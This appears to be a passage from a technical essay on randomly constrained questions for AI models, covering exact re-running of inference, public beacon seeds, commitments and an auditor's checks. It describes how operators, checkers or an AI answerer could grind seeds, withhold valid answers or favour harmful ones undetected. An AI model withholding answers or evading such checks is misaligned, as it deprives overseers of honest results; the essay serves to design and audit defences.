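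The third assumption lets the checker save work by re-running a random sample. If an operator alters 1% of its responses, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. But any question important enough for a random constraint is worth re-running every time.

### Making re-runs exact

If re-runs matched to the last bit, the operator would lose the freedom that rounding gives it. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that they often can. On the same type of GPU, with the same software and settings, standard programs gave identical results every time, except for some compressed models whose software added partial results in whatever order they arrived. Most of what the checker needs to know stays fixed, so the operator has to record only one changing number per step, the batch size, which is how many requests the server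 processed together. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the arithmetic of several types of Nvidia GPU on an ordinary processor, so the checker may not need the same hardware.

Other results broadly agree. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that 10,000 runs on two machines with the same type of GPU all matched exactly, while an older type gave slightly different scores. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes software that always adds numbers in the same order, which made one major part of the computation identical on three generations of GPU. But in *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), only 16 of 20 repeated runs matched token for token, so a checker has to test its own set-up.

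*Seal, Then Sample* offers cryptographic proofs as an alternative to re-running. A checker can verify such a proof in 46 seconds without the model's weights. However, one run of the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 2 took about 13.9 hours, and the proof covered only five of the computation's 163 pieces.

Even with exact re-running, the operator can still grind. For example, it could process the same request at 64 different batch sizes and keep the text it likes best, which gives it up to 6 bits of choice. The rules would have to fix the batch size in advance, as they fix k.

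### The model's own preferences

Re-running confirms that a particular model produced a text from a particular seed. It doesn't prevent the model from being biased towards one valid answer over another, because that bias is part of the probabilities that the trusted copy reproduces. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge a corresponding gap in their scheme, which offers no defence if the model reveals its own weights when it runs as intended.

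Suppose a model gives 90% of its probability to one harmful proof. A sampling seed draws from the model's own distribution, so about 90% of seeds lead to that proof, even if they come from a public beacon. The trusted copy then writes the same proof, and every token matches. But under the hash constraint of the running example, a lone survivor is harmful with probability 1/1,024, however strongly the model prefers the harmful answers, because a random constraint draws almost evenly from all the valid answers.

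If a checker receives no answer, re-running the model with the recorded seed can still show whether the model gave none or the operator discarded one. It can't show whether the model failed to find a survivor or found one and withheld it. To re-run a long search, the checker would also need a record of everything the model read, including tool output. The token tests described here covered single responses of about 500 tokens, far shorter than a search for a difficult proof.

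## A complete procedure and what an auditor can check

An auditor can't tell from an accepted answer that hashes to zero whether the checker drew one seed or ten thousand. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey, Barocas and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem for officials who let computers make random decisions. Even if a coin lands heads 99 times in 100, nobody can prove that a decision based on tails was improper. An official can also rerun a program until it gives the result they want, and a computer can try millions of values in minutes.

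Kroll and colleagues' main example is the lottery that awards 50,000 US residence visas a year. Its software appears to take random numbers from the operating system, so nobody can replay a draw, even with the full source code. They propose that the State Department publish commitments to the software and the applications, and compute every random choice from one recorded seed that it does not control. A constrained question needs a similar record.

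### One question from start to finish

Suppose a safety agency wants a timetable that assigns 250 factory inspections to 16 weeks. The week of each inspection takes four bits to encode, so every answer has exactly 1,000 bits, with no room for padding. Software can check whether a timetable follows the rules about staff, travel and deadlines. As before, 2²⁰ answers are valid and 2¹⁰ of those are harmful. In this example, the harmful ones leave certain factories without inspections for too long.

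The agency is the asker, a university laboratory is the checker, an AI model is the answerer and a rival laboratory is the auditor. Three other organisations run registration servers. The question is invented, but the round numbers follow the real quicknet schedule. Times are in UTC.

1. Monday 30 November 2026, 09:00. The laboratory draws a secret 256-bit string u and publishes a commitment to it. It does this before the agency finishes the question, so that it cannot choose u to suit the final wording.
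2. 11:00. The agency completes a file with the six frozen items, including the specification, the hash family and k = 21. The rules allow ten draws, one an hour from noon on Tuesday, and give the answerer 50 minutes each time. The agency adds the laboratory's commitment and, last of all, a random string of its own. The SHA-512 hash of the file is H.
3. 11:30. The agency registers H as question 7 with all three servers, and each signs a receipt with the time.
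4. 12:00. The laboratory opens u. It waits for the receipts because the agency could otherwise still change the file after learning u.
5. Tuesday 1 December, 12:00. Quicknet issues round 34,441,012, with the value R. People have had a day to see H. Anyone can now compute the seed, Z = SHA-512(H ‖ R ‖ u).
6. 12:01. The laboratory derives h from Z and gives it to the answerer. It tests any reply, and at 12:55 it announces the result, even if it has known it for half an hour.
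7. If there is no accepted answer, the laboratory repeats steps 5 and 6 with the next hour's round, up to the cap of ten draws.
8. After the last draw, the laboratory publishes the whole record, including the draws without an answer.

Suppose the answerer returns nothing twice and then sends a valid timetable that satisfies the third constraint. The record might look like this:

| Item | Record for question 7 |
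|---|---|
| Commitment to u | Published 30 November, 09:00 |
| H | Registered 30 November, 11:30, with three signed receipts |
| u and its nonce | Published 30 November, 12:00 |
| Draw 1 | Round 34,441,012, due 1 December, 12:00; no answer |
| Draw 2 | Round 34,442,212, due 13:00; no answer |
| Draw 3 | Round 34,443,412, due 14:00; timetable accepted |
| Draws 4 to 10 | Not used |
| Attachments, published at 15:00 | Frozen file, three quicknet signatures, timetable, log of the ordinary check |

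### What the second source adds

If the seed came from quicknet alone, anyone who could predict quicknet's values could fit the question to the seed. In this procedure they would also need u before the freeze. The laboratory knows u, but it cannot compute H in advance because the agency adds its random string last. So even if the agency or the laboratory could predict quicknet, it could not fit the question to the seed without the other's help.

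This fails if one organisation is both asker and checker, so in that case the auditor should make the commitment instead.

NIST recommends a similar combination, but has the user reveal the secret after the beacon value appears. That is the right order for NIST's own beacon, because an insider who knew the secret could choose a pulse to exploit it. Nobody can choose quicknet's values, so the laboratory can open its secret u before the quicknet value appears. It then doesn't know any seed when it has to open u, so it gains nothing by refusing unless it can predict quicknet.

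An official who hands out random values in order can favour someone by rearranging the list, so Kroll and colleagues suggest mixing in an identifier that the official cannot change, such as a social security number. Including H in the seed prevents the same manipulation for questions, as long as the servers accept only one H for question 7.

### The auditor's tests

The auditor can run most of the tests without the laboratory's help:

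1. Hash the frozen file and compare the result with H on all three receipts.
2. Check each quicknet signature, and confirm that its round is exactly the one the file names.
3. Hash u with its nonce and compare the result with the commitment published on Monday morning.
4. Recompute the three seeds, and derive A and b from each.
5. Run the ordinary check on the timetable with the frozen software, and confirm that the timetable hashes to zero under the third constraint.
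6. Compare the times. The commitment must come before H, H before the opening of u, and the opening before the first round.
7. Count the draws against the cap, and ask each server what it has registered under this number and its neighbours in the series.

For the second test, the auditor needs to know when each round was due. According to *Verifiable Randomness (VRF)*, MegaETH's guide for programmers on its blockchain, round N is due 1,692,803,367 + 3(N − 1) seconds after the start of 1970. For N = 34,441,012, this is 1,796,126,400 seconds, which is noon on 1 December 2026.

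Cloudflare's documentation explains how anyone can check a signature without the secret key. The members' servers jointly hold a secret number x, and the public key is X = xg, where g is a fixed point on a curve. Hashing the round number gives another point P, and the signature is σ = xP. A "pairing" is a function e with the property e(aP, bg) = e(P, g)ᵃᵇ. Therefore

e(σ, g) = e(xP, g) = e(P, g)ˣ = e(P, xg) = e(P, X).

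The auditor knows σ, g, P and X, so they can compute both ends and compare them.

The signature can come from any website, even an untrusted one, because a false signature would fail this test. But *A guide on how to use drand properly* (McClurg, 2023) advises confirming the public key through a separate channel. A laboratory that supplied both the key and the signatures could have produced them on its own computer.

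The file must also specify how to turn a signature into R. MegaETH's guide warns that the same signature can be written in 48 or 96 bytes, and the two forms have different hashes. If the file did not specify which form to use, the laboratory could choose between two seeds in every draw.

These tests take little computing. Software by Karamuk and colleagues verified a receipt covering 100,000 items in under a quarter of a second on a laptop. The ordinary check usually takes longest, especially if the answer is a large proof. An auditor of constrained questions should accept a record only if every test succeeds, as the protocol by Karamuk and colleagues does.

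### What the auditor cannot tell

The auditor cannot confirm that the accepted timetable was the only survivor. With k = 21 and fully independent hashing, a draw that has any survivor has exactly one 77% of the time. In the other 23%, the answerer could choose among two or more. Another model might find a second survivor under the same seed, which would show that the accepted timetable was not the only one, but failing to find one would not show that it was.

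The auditor also cannot tell whether the answerer had nothing to return in the first two draws. TrueNorth's *Draw Details* (2026), a record from a commercial raffle, has a similar gap. It lists three ticket numbers from one draw. The first two, 280 and 853, were unsold, so the third, 3749, won. Publishing the failed attempts is good practice, but an outsider would need a list of sold tickets, fixed before the draw, to confirm that nobody held the first two. The timetable has no equivalent list of valid answers.

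Many records together give better evidence of withholding. Over 100 single draws, an honest answerer that finds every survivor should answer about 39 times, give or take 5. If it answers only 20 times, chance is very unlikely to be the reason. It may have withheld half its answers, but it would also answer about 20 times if there were fewer than half as many valid answers as the checker thought.

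An early leak of the seed might leave no trace either. According to drand, the operators of 12 of the 22 servers behind quicknet could have caused one by colluding in 2023. The laboratory could also have told the agency u on Monday morning. Kroll and colleagues mention a similar case, in which an employee of the association behind the US lottery game Hot Lotto installed software on the computer that controlled the draw and used what it revealed to buy winning tickets. It took an investigation to uncover the scheme, and a court convicted the employee.

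Finally, the auditor cannot rule out unregistered trials. The agency could have tried drafts of the question on the same model over the weekend, looked at typical answers, and tightened the rules so that the timetables it prefers made up a larger share of the valid ones. The laboratory could have queried several copies of the model under the third constraint and picked the answer it preferred from those that passed. If another company hosts the model, the auditor may find some of these trials in that company's request log, and re-running a recorded response can confirm which model wrote it, but neither check helps if the trials ran on a copy that nobody logged.

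A related weakness is that an asker can fill the set of valid answers with many versions of one answer. Kroll and colleagues admit a similar problem with their redesigned visa lottery, which would not easily prove that every entry belongs to a real applicant. An official could add invented entries and give any place they won to a friend. In the asker's case, suppose the timetable includes five dummy inspections, and the rules let them fall in any week if the other 245 follow the agency's favourite plan. That plan then has 16⁵ versions, or about a million, which make up roughly half of all valid answers. The auditor has to read the specification to notice this, because every hash and receipt would be in order.

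In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, Kim (2017) made the broader objection to Kroll and colleagues that technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes often lie in society and not in the code. Kroll and colleagues also accept that proving software matches its specification does not make the specification good policy. Likewise, the procedure does not protect against a rule that leaves every factory in one district uninspected.

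### Six sources compared

The table compares each source on its own. The worked procedure combines the last one with a commitment.

| Source | What the answerer can know before the freeze | How the checker can manipulate it | What an auditor can verify | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private draw by the checker | Nothing, if the draw comes after the freeze | By drawing until it likes the result | Only that the answer satisfies the constraint | Almost none |
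| Committed draw | Nothing, unless the seed leaks or the AI breaks the commitment | By fitting the seed or the question to the other, or refusing to open | That the seed has not changed since the commitment | One published hash |
| Joint draw | Nothing, unless the parties collude or the commitment fails | By colluding, or refusing to open if it made the commitment | Both strings and the commitment, but not that either party was honest | A second party for every draw |
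| Hash of the question | The seed of every draft it sees or helps write | By testing drafts, if it can edit them | The seed, but not how many drafts someone tested | Almost none |
| Long-standing public seed | The seed itself | By fitting k, the format or the check to the seed | The seed, but not whether someone fitted the question to it | Almost none |
| Beacon round named in advance | Nothing, unless it can predict the beacon | By abandoning draws, or backdating with the servers' help | The value and its round, and the order of events if one required server is honest | Registration and a wait |

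The beacon is the best single source of randomness for an outside audience. A joint draw is a good alternative when only two rivals need convincing.

### Failures and their visible signs

- Late registration: a receipt has a time after the opening of u or after the named round.
- A second version of the question: the servers hold different hashes under one number.
- An abandoned question: a number in the series has no published result.
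- A false beacon value: the signature does not verify, or belongs to another round.
- A constraint altered after the draw: the answer hashes to zero only with a different k or byte order from the one in the file.
- A refusal to open: the commitment has no matching string. The laboratory may have lost u, never had a valid one or disliked the result. Kroll and colleagues suggest that overseers assume the worst, as courts may when someone destroys evidence.
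- A message in the timing: the laboratory announces results at irregular times instead of at 55 minutes past the hour.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, picks ten members of its nominating committee at random from a list of volunteers. The IETF's 2006 call set a closing date of 9 August and a draw on 16 August, based on the number of shares traded in 12 stocks. A dispute over who was eligible delayed publication of the list, and members objected after the draw. The committee's chair replied on the IETF discussion list that the names were in alphabetical order, which left no choice, though the appearance was "not ideal". On 30 August the chair reset the selection, in an announcement preserved on the Interesting People mailing list (2006).

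One side in a thread on the IETF list argued that only a reset could ensure the selection was unbiased. Ned Freed objected in another IETF message that the organisation's written procedure already covered this problem and that the chair had not followed it. Both had a point. A list still in dispute near the draw gives people reason to suspect bias, since adding or removing one name can change the result. But a reset after people have seen the result is a redraw, and anyone who dislikes the outcome has a reason to demand one. For a constrained question, the frozen rules should specify what happens after a late registration. The simplest rule is that the servers reject the registration before the draw, and the question then needs a new number and a later round.

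### A lighter procedure

Most of this is unnecessary for a low-stakes question. The checker can put the question, the format, the checking software, k and the quicknet round for noon tomorrow in one file, and send the file's hash to someone outside the team who keeps dated email. At noon the seed is SHA-512(H ‖ R). This version has no committed contribution or registration server, so it fails if someone can predict quicknet or if the recipient lies about the date.

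All ten constraints can come from one beacon value, hashed with each of the numbers 1 to 10, because this gives the answerer only slightly more influence than ten separate draws would. The IETF also reuses its random seeds to fill vacancies. When a volunteer picked in 2015 could not serve, Alvestrand (2015), in *Nomcom 2015*, announced a re-run with the same algorithm and seeds to find the eleventh name.

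The auditor can save work by testing only some records, using a later beacon value to pick them. Karamuk and colleagues give a formula for when this deters cheating. If a checker gains G by cheating undetected and loses L when caught, it does at least as well by being honest when the chance of detection is at least G/(G + L). An auditor who tests one record in ten therefore needs a penalty of at least nine times the gain, assuming the tests would expose the cheating.

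A common mistake when picking one of seven records is to take one byte of the beacon value and use its remainder after division by 7. This does not choose evenly, because a byte has 256 possible values, so four of the records each have a 37 in 256 chance of being picked and the other three each have a 36 in 256 chance. McClurg's remedy is to reject the surplus values, here 252 to 255, and draw again.

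### Confidential questions

If the question must stay secret, the agency can still register H, because the random string stops outsiders from guessing the file. The laboratory then publishes the receipts, the quicknet rounds and a commitment to the answer. It shows the file and the answer only to the auditor, who runs the usual tests under a duty of confidentiality.

The laboratory should also open u only to the auditor. If u were public, anyone could derive the constraint and use it to test guesses at the answer, since a wrong guess has only a one-in-two-million chance of hashing to zero. Someone who listed all the valid timetables could narrow them down to the real one and, on average, half a false candidate. The committed contribution therefore also serves to hide the constraint from the public.

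Outsiders then have to trust the auditor, unless the laboratory adds a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. In the general form Kroll and colleagues describe, an organisation publishes commitments to its rule, input and result, and proves that applying the rule to the input gives the result. For question 7, the laboratory would prove that the committed timetable passes the committed check and hashes to zero under the constraint derived from H, R and u.

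Such a proof does not have to cover the AI's own computation. Rinberg and colleagues put the time needed to prove that at hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models the size of Llama 2, so 500 tokens could take days. A timetable check is a far smaller computation, and proving it is probably feasible. Checking a proof of millions of lines takes much more computation, so a trusted auditor is the more realistic choice for a secret question of that kind.
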